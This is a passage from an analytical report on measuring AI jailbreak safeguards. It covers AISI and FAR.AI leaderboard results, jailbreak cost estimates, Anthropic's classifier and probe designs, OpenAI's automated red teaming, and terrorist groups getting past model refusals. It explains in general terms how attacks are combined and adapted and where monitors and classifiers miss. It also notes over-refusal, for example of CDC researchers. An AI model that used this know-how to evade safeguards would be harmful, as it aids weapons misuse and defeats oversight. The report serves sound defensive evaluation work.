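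Human hours may also become a worse measure as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An automated attack may take very little expert time but still need a lot of computing power or a huge number of queries, and a developer might notice the queries. Future tests should probably report expert time, computing power and the number of queries.

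The choice of requests is another limitation. OpenAI supplied the malicious queries for the GPT-5.5 test, and AISI generally tests whether a model breaks its own company's policy. This avoids a dispute over whether the model should refuse the requests, because the developer has already agreed that it should. But the tests may miss a dangerous request that the company forgot to prohibit or chose to allow. Two companies with different policies could also get the same result even though their safeguards permit quite different things. A common set of requests written by the government would make comparisons fairer, though AISI would have to keep it secret so that developers could not train on it.

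The lack of names in the trends report is harder to make up for. AISI says the report is meant to show broad trends, not to compare developers. Anonymity probably also makes companies more willing to cooperate, which AISI depends on because its agreements with them are voluntary. But a hospital or bank choosing between two models cannot find out from the report which one failed to resist a basic jailbreak, and the company responsible loses no customers over it.

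## Comparisons of models under identical attacks

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ran the same attacks against the flagship models of four American companies and published the results by name on a public leaderboard. The models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Because every model faced the same attacks and the same requests, a large difference in the results probably reflects a difference in safeguards. It is harder to draw that conclusion from two AISI searches that took place months apart.

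### How FAR.AI ran the test

For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI began with 67 known attack techniques, most of which it adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These combine in more than 100 million ways, too many to try, so FAR.AI used 1,000 combinations drawn at random by a computer and another 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer. All of them were fixed attacks, meaning that FAR.AI wrote the messages in advance and sent them unchanged, whatever the model answered.

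Each attack included one of 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half make their harmful purpose plain, while the other half are technical requests that mention no purpose but ask for things with little legitimate use. Two outside experts rated each technical request.

Sending all 1,500 combinations with all 360 requests to four models would take 2.16 million conversations, so FAR.AI screened the combinations in three stages, separately for each model and domain. A combination first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones. FAR.AI tested those that passed both stages on the domain's full set of 72 requests, and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of them (75%).

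The first stage needs only 240,000 conversations and discards few effective jailbreaks. If each request succeeds or fails independently, a jailbreak with a 75% success rate has a 97% chance of passing this stage, and one with a 20% success rate has about a 6% chance.

### Hundreds of jailbreaks or none

The first two columns of figures count jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain. The last column counts requests that a model answered at least once in ten tries without a jailbreak.

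| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen combinations | Direct requests answered, of 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The raw counts understate how much expertise helped, because the expert's pool of combinations was half the size of the random one. The share of combinations that worked rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini, although the expert hadn't tailored them to either model. The two searches ranked the ten pairings of Grok and Gemini with the five domains in nearly the same order by success rate (a correlation of 0.93), so a developer could use a random search to find out where an expert would succeed most often.

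Gemini and Sol each answered one direct request out of 360, but the expert found 231 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for Sol. A customer who tried only direct requests would think the two models equally safe.

Random search found no universal jailbreak against the biological safeguards of any of the four models. One likely reason is that all four companies filter biology requests before the model starts to answer. When FAR.AI sent the technical biology requests directly, these filters rejected between 81% and 100% of them. For the technical cyber requests, the rejection rate before the model started to answer was 100% for Fable 5, 81% for Sol, and zero for both Gemini and Grok. This fits AISI's observation that a company may build a classifier for one subject and rely on refusal training for the rest.

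But early filtering can't be the whole explanation. Grok's system rejected 39% of the technical chemistry requests before the model answered, while Sol's rejected only 3%. Yet random search found universal chemistry jailbreaks for Grok and none for Sol. Refusal training or some later check must have stopped the attacks on Sol.

FAR.AI also tested the previous model, Grok 4.3. Ten of the expert-chosen combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. SpaceXAI seems to have fixed the safeguards for biology but not for the other domains.

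### What the grader missed

FAR.AI could not read several hundred thousand answers by hand, so it used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, to score each answer on whether it complied, whether it was relevant, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. To check the scores, FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 answers and rechecked every disagreement with the model. The model wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that were not successful jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

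FAR.AI concludes that there may be more jailbreaks than it counted. Its grader missed some successes, and a jailbreak had to score 75% to count as universal. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach that threshold. In biology, the grader missed a third of successes, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67%.

The absence of universal biology jailbreaks is therefore weaker evidence than the absence of other universal jailbreaks. The misses probably aren't spread evenly, because a full, detailed answer should be easier to recognise than a borderline one, and the ten biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 did reach the threshold. Biology results with the threshold at 50% would still be useful.

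The grader is less likely to explain the results on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. FAR.AI's staff checked 200 randomly chosen answers from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's headline figures are average costs of $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Each is its spending on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies total spending of about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, gives $24 for Grok's cyber safeguards alone. The post overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information in every domain. That figure is the average for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and none was universal in biology on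 Grok 4.5.

An attacker needs one jailbreak rather than 63, so FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding the first:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate.

The price per attempt is what the developer charges for one request and its answer. The number of candidates tried depends on how common working jailbreaks are. The number of attempts per candidate depends on how sure the attacker wants to be that a jailbreak works reliably. FAR.AI puts full confirmation at 103 attempts.

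That number comes from a standard calculation in statistics. The attacker wants to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works only 75% of the time. A few tries can't do that, because luck easily produces a difference of ten percentage points. FAR.AI allows a 5% chance of accepting the weaker jailbreak and a 20% chance of rejecting the better one. In the normal distribution those chances correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations, and the number of attempts needed is

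((1.645 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.10)² ≈ 102.6,

which rounds up to 103. The square roots measure how much the result of a single try varies, and 0.10 is the gap between the two success rates. Telling 75% from 80% would take about 440 attempts.

FAR.AI assumes an attacker would first try each candidate on 8 requests and drop it if fewer than half succeed. If one candidate in ten passes this check, the average falls from 103 attempts per candidate to 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5. FAR.AI estimates that the check reduces the effort of the search by a factor of roughly 5 to 11.

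Finally, FAR.AI raises its cost figure when the working jailbreaks are near-duplicates, because ten variations on one technique amount to one weakness rather than ten. With this correction, a first jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 in each of the four domains where random search broke Grok, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini.

These estimates are higher than $58 and $24 because of the correction and the stricter confirmation. Without those two differences, the average price of a jailbreak and the expected price of the first one would be about the same. Cyber has the lowest average price on Grok ($24) but the highest estimate for a first jailbreak ($206). That could happen if many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on one another, or only just passed the threshold.

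The correction for duplicates is debatable. If 63 of 1,000 combinations work, an attacker who tries them at random needs about 16 tries on average to find one that works, whether or not the 63 resemble each other. Similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to stop many similar jailbreaks with one repair. The $102 to $206 range may be more useful as a measure of how many separate weaknesses Grok has than as a price. FAR.AI says that its figures assume an attacker with its tools, and that for anyone else they show only which models are harder to break.

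Where random search found no working jailbreaks, the formula would divide by zero, so FAR.AI instead uses three, the largest number reasonably consistent with finding none. If samples of this size contained three on average, about 5% of them would contain none. FAR.AI therefore infers, with 95% confidence, that an attacker searching the same way would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

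Three in every 1,000 of the more than 100 million combinations could be jailbreaks, which would be over 300,000. The $14,200 figure is the same for all twelve pairings of model and domain in which random search found nothing, so it can't show whether Fable 5 or Sol is harder to break.

FAR.AI says the gap between the models is more than a hundredfold, but that figure compares an average price for Grok with a statistical lower bound for the others. When both sides of the comparison use the formula's estimates, the gap is at least 69-fold to 139-fold for Grok, depending on the domain, and at least 24-fold to 46-fold for Gemini. The dollar amounts depend heavily on the settings. FAR.AI's median estimate for Grok ranged from $120 to $925 as it varied the first check, but Grok was always the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest.

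The formula also has no term for lost accounts. Even a cheap search involves hundreds of harmful requests, and the model refuses many of them, so a developer that watches for repeated refusals has a good chance of noticing the search.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Two models withstood all 1,500 combinations, but AISI broke both with hours or days of work. These results are consistent because AISI's experts could learn from each failure.

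FAR.AI left out all methods that change an attack in response to the model's answers, because running them on every request and model would have cost too much. It expects such methods to do better against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

In an invented example, three layers of safeguards each let through one in 100 variations of an attack, independently of the others. A fixed attack has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past all three, so 1,000 fixed attacks have about a 0.1% chance of producing a success. An attacker who can see which layer stopped the last attempt can work on one layer at a time, at about 100 tries each, and needs around 300 tries in total. Real layers don't fit these assumptions so neatly, and most attackers see less than AISI's testers did. But extra layers may multiply the number of tries needed with fixed attacks while only adding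 to the number needed with good feedback. Developers therefore have a reason not to reveal which layer blocked a request, although honest customers would like to know.

Timing probably matters as well. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI reported before launch.

So an attacker who adapts could spend less than $14,200. For example, a specialist who charged $300 an hour and needed 20 hours would cost $6,000. Davies makes the broader point that attacks become more sophisticated as defences improve, and a fixed list of attacks will miss that.

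Other adaptive tests in 2026 also got past models' safeguards. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at the networking company Cisco drew information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran covert tests that spring on those three and Grok. Each produced a feasible plan for an attack in under 12 hours, according to *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The GAO gave two of the platforms a bombing scenario and the other two an attack on the electrical grid, so its test is a poor basis for ranking them.

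### Severity, false positives and changes after release

Rohin Shah, who directs work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that FAR.AI's results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection is reasonable, because FAR.AI chose realistic harmful requests over worst cases. Safeguards may recognise the worst cases more easily, so Gemini could be better defended where the stakes are highest. FAR.AI also acknowledges that its experts disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives requests, and that it did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker.

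The severity of the requests doesn't explain why Gemini did worse than the two models for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks, since all three received the same requests. FAR.AI also asked each model to classify the requests without answering them, and Gemini either labelled each of the 360 requests as harmful or refused to classify it. Gemini's safeguards therefore failed on requests that the model could recognise as harmful when asked.

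More seriously, FAR.AI's test does not measure false positives, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Fable 5's system rejected every direct harmful request in all five domains before the model answered. That is impressive, but it may partly reflect Anthropic's large safety margin. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

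Some newer comparisons also count refusals of harmless requests as errors. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduced an index combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the first. One of the index's five tests uses common jailbreak techniques. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without any classifiers, as a motivated attacker would encounter them.

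A comparison may also go out of date because a model's results can change after release while its name stays the same. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of the same 542 biology prompts on models from ten developers. Between early October and early November 2026, most results stayed about the same, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

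### Open-weight and newer models

FAR.AI's leaderboard began with only closed models, but three of the same researchers had tested an open-weight model two months earlier. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, but three simple attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. The slowest attack took about 150 minutes of effort, and the quickest took 15 because it reused, unchanged, a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous DeepSeek model.

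The model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken. FAR.AI later used a jailbroken copy to write harmful requests for the leaderboard. Struppek and colleagues ran their attacks through DeepSeek's own service. The company could have put a filter in front of the model there, which it can't do for downloaded copies. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

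MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, found the same contrast between direct requests and attacks in a much larger group of models. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark tested 39 text models with 1,200 prompts and measured each one's "resilience gap", the drop in a model's share of safe answers when it is attacked. Under attack, 35 models got a lower grade, and the average drop was 19.81 percentage points.

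The automated grader passed 17.1% of unsafe answers as safe and marked 29.7% of safe answers as unsafe. If it made these errors equally often with and without attacks, the results would understate the average fall. The measured fall would be about 53% of the true one (1 − 0.171 − 0.297 = 0.532), which would be about 37 points. MLCommons considers the error rates too high for important decisions and published the results without naming the models. It planned a version with named results and a better grader for early 2026.

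FAR.AI has promised to update its leaderboard as new models appear, but its July results predate Google's Gemini 4 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's own tests, covers both. For each of 54 models, it gives the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards. On biological weapons, that chance is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. On chemical weapons, it is 1.4% for Astra and 5.7% for Neon.

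A model can have a break rate of 2.9% and no universal jailbreak if different attacks succeed on different requests. Such rates still matter when an attacker needs only one answer. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would have a 77% chance of breaking Astra's biological safeguards at least once and a 96% chance of breaking Neon's, so the twofold difference between their break rates would matter little to a patient attacker.

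Gray Swan takes its attacks from public prize contests, in which people can adapt their attacks to a model's answers. In its November 2026 contest, the break rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The attackers' skill also seems to vary a lot. In contest figures covering 26 models, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any of them.

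### A minimum standard

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0. To meet it, a model's safeguards must stop every jailbreak in a listed set of known or easily discovered ones from reliably producing practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI included only attacks that developers can resist with publicly described defences that several companies already use. A model that fails therefore lacks protection its competitors have. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail the standard on the July results.

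As FAR.AI says, passing the standard certifies nothing. Version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks, so a model that AISI can break in an afternoon could still meet it. Even for the listed techniques, testing 1,500 of more than 100 million combinations can't show that the rest would fail. Because the list is public, developers can also train their models against it. That would improve safety as long as attackers use the same techniques, but a pass would then be weaker evidence of how a model handles other techniques. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change.

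FAR.AI says in its launch post that security is a choice rather than a limit of technology. The evidence supports that for these attacks, since two companies stopped all of them. However, FAR.AI credits the best results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Those safeguards may also block honest users, and FAR.AI doesn't measure how many.

FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. A hospital or bank could also use it to rule out models that fail. To choose among the models that pass, the buyer would need results from adaptive tests and figures for false positives.

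## Developers' tests of their own safeguards

Most false-positive figures come from developers, because only they can observe a safeguard on real customer traffic. They can also switch safeguards off one at a time, and they know what each one costs to run. Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of the classifiers that screen Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

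### Training a classifier from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The method starts with a "constitution", a list in plain English of what a model may and may not help with. The version for chemical weapons, for example, allows explaining high-school chemistry but forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals.

The classifiers need many examples of each category, and real ones are rare, so Anthropic generates them with a model that has no refusal training. This model writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Software translates and rewords the examples and adds known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content when it is disguised. The classifiers also train on harmless text from contractors to learn what ordinary use looks like. When a new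 threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for attackers to supply them.

One classifier reads the request. A second reads the answer as Claude writes it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the answer stops. Customers can therefore read an answer as it appears, but Anthropic can't take back what they have already seen. Because one estimate above the threshold stops the answer, in the later part of training Anthropic scores this classifier on its highest estimate so far in the answer.

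### Two systems behind the 2025 results

Anthropic first let people attack a prototype. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Participants knew how the system worked and, for most of the programme, could revise a submission once after learning which answers had counted.

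None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. The most successful ones mostly exploited weaknesses in the automated grading, so their scores probably overstate how useful their answers were. On a sample of the participants' prompts, refusal training reduced the attack success rate only from about 16% to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding the output classifier lowered it to 0.5%.

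Sharma and colleagues put the effort at over 3,000 hours, the cautious end of their range, with a central estimate of 4,720 hours. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 per hour using the central estimate. That is low pay for an expert, although the chance of earning $15,000 may have motivated some participants to continue.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public chat service, too much for a commercial product. Anthropic therefore built a second system, with classifiers that used less compute and many more examples of harmless requests, and tested it on questions about chemical weapons. In automated tests with jailbreaks that weren't used in training, the jailbreaks' success rate fell from 86% with refusal training alone to less than 5% with the classifiers. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of traffic and added 23.7% to the compute needed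 to run the model.

The paper's abstract reports 3,000 hours of human attacks alongside a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals, but the two figures describe different systems. People attacked a prototype that refused nearly half of all traffic, while the version with the 0.38-point increase was tested only with automated attacks. That increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it was larger for questions about chemistry. When Anthropic applied the improved method to the prototype's broader CBRN rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

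Anthropic also ran a public challenge in 2025, and some participants bypassed the safeguards. This is consistent with the paper's caveat that its recruits represented only some of the people who might attack a real system.

### Reading the whole exchange

By January 2026 Anthropic had tested a later version of the two-classifier design, set to refuse few honest users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that red-teamers found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities" in it, which were attacks that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of these worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. The prototype had a better record, probably in large part because it refused more readily, though the questions and the guarded model had also changed since 2025.

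The main weakness was that neither classifier saw the whole conversation. The attacks that exploited this also made the model less capable. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Anthropic took the variation as a warning that someone could probably find an attack that weakened the model less.

It replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. This cost about 50% more to run, so Anthropic looked for ways to reduce the cost. One was to screen in stages, much like the two tiers on OpenAI's Astra, except that the cheap first classifier looks for signs of a jailbreak rather than for a sensitive topic. A false alarm at that stage uses a little more computing but doesn't block anyone, so Anthropic can set the first classifier to flag even slight signs of a jailbreak.

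The other reduction in computation came from probes, which are simple classifiers that use the numbers the model computes internally as it runs. Claude computes these numbers anyway, and a probe only multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a medium-sized open-weight model, the paper estimates that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. To keep one odd word from setting off an alarm, Anthropic trains the probe on its average score over 16 tokens. Training also gives most weight to the places where the probe scores harm as most likely, so that it doesn't learn to flag the harmless opening of an answer that turns harmful later.

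Probes and separate classifiers tend to make different mistakes, which is what layered safeguards need. In the final system, a probe watches all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. For those conversations the system blocks or allows according to

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The table gives Anthropic's results for the four designs, with the cost of the two-classifier design set at 100.

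| Design | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the two-classifier design still added about 23.7% to the cost of running a model, as it did in 2025, the final design would add less than 1%.

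The fall in refusals is smaller than the paper's main comparison suggests. The paper contrasts 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but it reports 0.073% for the two-classifier design, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. At 0.05%, the system refuses 500 of every million requests, and because attackers are rare, most of those probably come from honest users. That is still a very low rate for a system that people found hard to break.

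It is less certain that the final design is harder to break than the old one. Testing found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 queries. If the final design were exactly as weak as the old one, that many queries would have found 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the model to answer all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours of work.

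According to a footnote in the paper, bounty participants also found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage design, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The probe may have closed the gaps those experts used. But when participants in a bounty find nothing, the result mainly shows what they could do for the money on offer.

### Searching for jailbreaks by computer

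OpenAI has put much of its effort into automated red teaming. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it used computing power equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, to look for universal jailbreaks. A thousand of these chips would need about a month to do that much computing. The search methods included reinforcement learning, in which an attacking program improves by trial and error.

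OpenAI tried the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with runs lasting hundreds of steps. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the figure fell to zero.

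The 10% figure is probably the better guide to how the safeguards would perform against a new attack, since it dates from before OpenAI repaired them. The zero figure shows only that the repair worked on this jailbreak. AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks in the same model, often within hours. An automated search can use enormous computing power on the kinds of attack it is good at and still miss something a person would try early on.

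OpenAI also gave four private red-teaming companies more than a month with the model, starting on 3 June 2026, and says it dealt with everything they found before launch. It promised to keep the automated search running after release and has a team to respond to new jailbreaks. This seems sensible, because a search before launch can't cover techniques that people invent later. The most useful figure OpenAI could publish about this work is how long it usually takes to fix a jailbreak after it is discovered.

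The GPT-5.6 system card also gives the monitoring system's recall, the share of high-risk test cases it flags. Recall was 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, so the system missed about one in five cybersecurity cases. OpenAI chose difficult and borderline cases, so recall on more blatant requests may well be higher. But recall is hard to judge without a matching false-positive rate, which OpenAI doesn't give.

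OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. This figure is similarly hard to interpret, because the increase could come from better detection, a wider safety margin or both. OpenAI acknowledges that the new safeguards hinder some harmless users and lets them retry their requests on a less capable model.

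### A barrier at every step

OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.6's safeguards to be unbreakable when it released the model. It released the model anyway partly because an attacker must complete a chain of steps to cause severe harm. OpenAI says it has placed barriers throughout that chain, so that an attacker who completes one step will still be stopped at a later one.

In an invented example, an attack takes ten steps, and an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past the barrier at each. If the barriers are independent and one failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing the attack is

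0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to connect their bounty to real harm. They assume that each of ten steps has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, so all ten would get one only 0.6% of the time. They present the model as an illustration and note that it treats the steps as independent.

Now suppose that the attacker has a 20% chance of finding one jailbreak that defeats eight of the ten barriers at once. Only two barriers remain, so the chance of completing the attack is about

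0.2 × 0.5² = 5%.

That is about 50 times as high, even though no barrier has become weaker against other attacks. Retries have an even larger effect. If the attacker can try each barrier three times, the chance of passing any one of them rises to 87.5%, and the chance of passing all ten rises to 26%.

| Assumption | 50% chance of passing each barrier | 25% chance of passing each barrier |
|---|---|---|
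| Independent barriers, one try | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Independent barriers, three tries per step | 26% | 0.4% |
| One try, with a 20% chance of a jailbreak that defeats eight barriers | 5% | 1.3% |

Halving the chance of passing each barrier makes the attack about a thousand times less likely in the first row, but only about four times less likely in the last. If a shared jailbreak is the main danger, a developer would do better to make that jailbreak harder to find, or to add a barrier it can't affect.

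OpenAI seems to agree about the danger, since it concentrates on universal jailbreaks and argues that an attack would take exponentially more resources if every turn needed a separate jailbreak. In its CyberGym test, before the repair, one jailbreak got past all the safeguards for long enough to complete a tenth of the tasks, which shows that this danger is realistic.

A single disguised request may get past both refusal training and the classifiers, but some barriers lie outside the AI system. Someone trying to make a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work, and a disguised prompt doesn't directly help with either. In a cyberattack, the model may be able to carry out many of the steps itself. The chain argument is therefore probably stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's monitor also has lower recall for cyberattacks.

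### New models against old ones

OpenAI's tests often compare a new model with the one before it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests cover refusal training, which is only one of the safeguards on the released product.

Such a comparison can easily make the newer model look better than it is. OpenAI explains that attacking programs wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models, so it expected those models to do badly. As a check, half the prompts came from an attacking program that had played no part in Astra's training. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adapted over several turns. This result is more convincing because those attackers differed a good deal from the ones used in training.

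A model can improve a lot and still be easy to break. If it refuses 91.5% of prompts of this kind, an attacker who tries eight independent ones has about an even chance that at least one will work. The classifiers would stop some of those attempts, but the comparison between Astra and Sol doesn't measure how many.

Newer models don't always have stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of refusals on the most severe biology requests, the share of safe responses fell slightly, from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Meanwhile, the share of harmless biology requests handled without an unnecessary refusal rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. OpenAI may have judged this a good trade, particularly as classifiers provide further protection. GPT-6.2's jailbreak resistance also slipped, though Mowshowitz describes the slip as partly mitigated.

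SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a more serious fault that outside testers found in the same model. With its biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening, though earlier models had refused such requests in the same condition. The versions with full production safeguards refused the task throughout, so a test of the complete product would not have revealed that one of its layers was close to useless. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both singly, to locate weaknesses, and together, to see how the product will behave.

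OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every request in the test. SecureBio had received access on 26 October 2026 and reported its first findings four days later. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Outsiders found the fault only because OpenAI let them test the model with a safeguard missing, which no ordinary customer can do.

### Who sets the threshold

Developers decide which questions a jailbreak must answer, and that choice strongly affects the test's result. In Anthropic's 2025 bounty, only four reports got a sufficiently detailed answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 got one to the easiest. If the test had used ten questions as easy as that one, participants might have found a universal jailbreak.

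The results also depend on the pass mark. Nine of the 2025 reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions, so Anthropic would have reported nine universal jailbreaks instead of none if it had required seven answers. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final 2026 design yielded answers to at least six of eight questions. That meets the 75% that FAR.AI requires for a universal jailbreak, although the two organisations grade answers differently. *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines a universal jailbreak in a footnote as one that consistently works on a majority of questions, but its headline result requires all eight.

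Anthropic's stricter test is defensible because a novice who needs help with every stage of making a weapon may fail if a single answer is missing. But someone with some training could fill in the gaps, so six answers might be enough. Publishing the number of attacks that reached each possible threshold would let readers apply their own.

Disagreements over the threshold also arise after release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. Anthropic later published a detailed list of the cyber harms that Fable 5's classifiers are designed to prevent and those they are not. With such a list, outsiders can check whether the company meant to block a given answer, and can also argue that it should have blocked more.

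False positives depend on the company's choices in the same way. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks, in which a less capable model takes over, by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic expected the update to benefit users asking about symptoms or laboratory results, among others. If the update let no additional dangerous requests through, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks had been unnecessary. Anthropic would have to run the same jailbreaks against the old and new safeguards to find out whether more dangerous requests now get through.

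## Recorded misuse and how much a jailbreak helps

Besides red-teamers, who have permission to break safeguards, people who mean harm have got past them. A few of these cases are well documented, but the accounts come either from people who took part or from the company whose model they used, and neither knows everything that happened.

### Boko Haram's AI units

In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, published a study of how the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram uses AI. As HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports, Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the group's two main factions. The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the tools they had used.

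Both factions had units of five to 20 people that questioned AI models on behalf of everyone else, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the models and passed their questions up to commanders. Operatives linked to Islamic State supplied laptops and paid subscriptions, and taught selected commanders how to write prompts and get past restrictions. The whole group could therefore benefit even if only a few people knew how to jailbreak a model.

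The models refused some requests about weapons, explosives and attack planning. Trained users then found a way round the refusal, asked their trainers for help, changed accounts or tried a different model. Former members said that AI had helped them build more powerful bombs and plan better-coordinated attacks with smaller units. One recalled learning that it sometimes made sense to send only 20 fighters, after the group had sent 200 on an attack and lost 60.

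It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from AI. Boko Haram was bombing cities more than a decade before ChatGPT existed, and its fighters may have improved with practice. HSToday notes that the study neither measures AI's contribution nor claims that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International quotes a stronger-sounding passage, according to which several improvements together enabled coordinated drone attacks that no single one would have. But that passage compares several improvements with one, rather than a group that has AI with one that doesn't.

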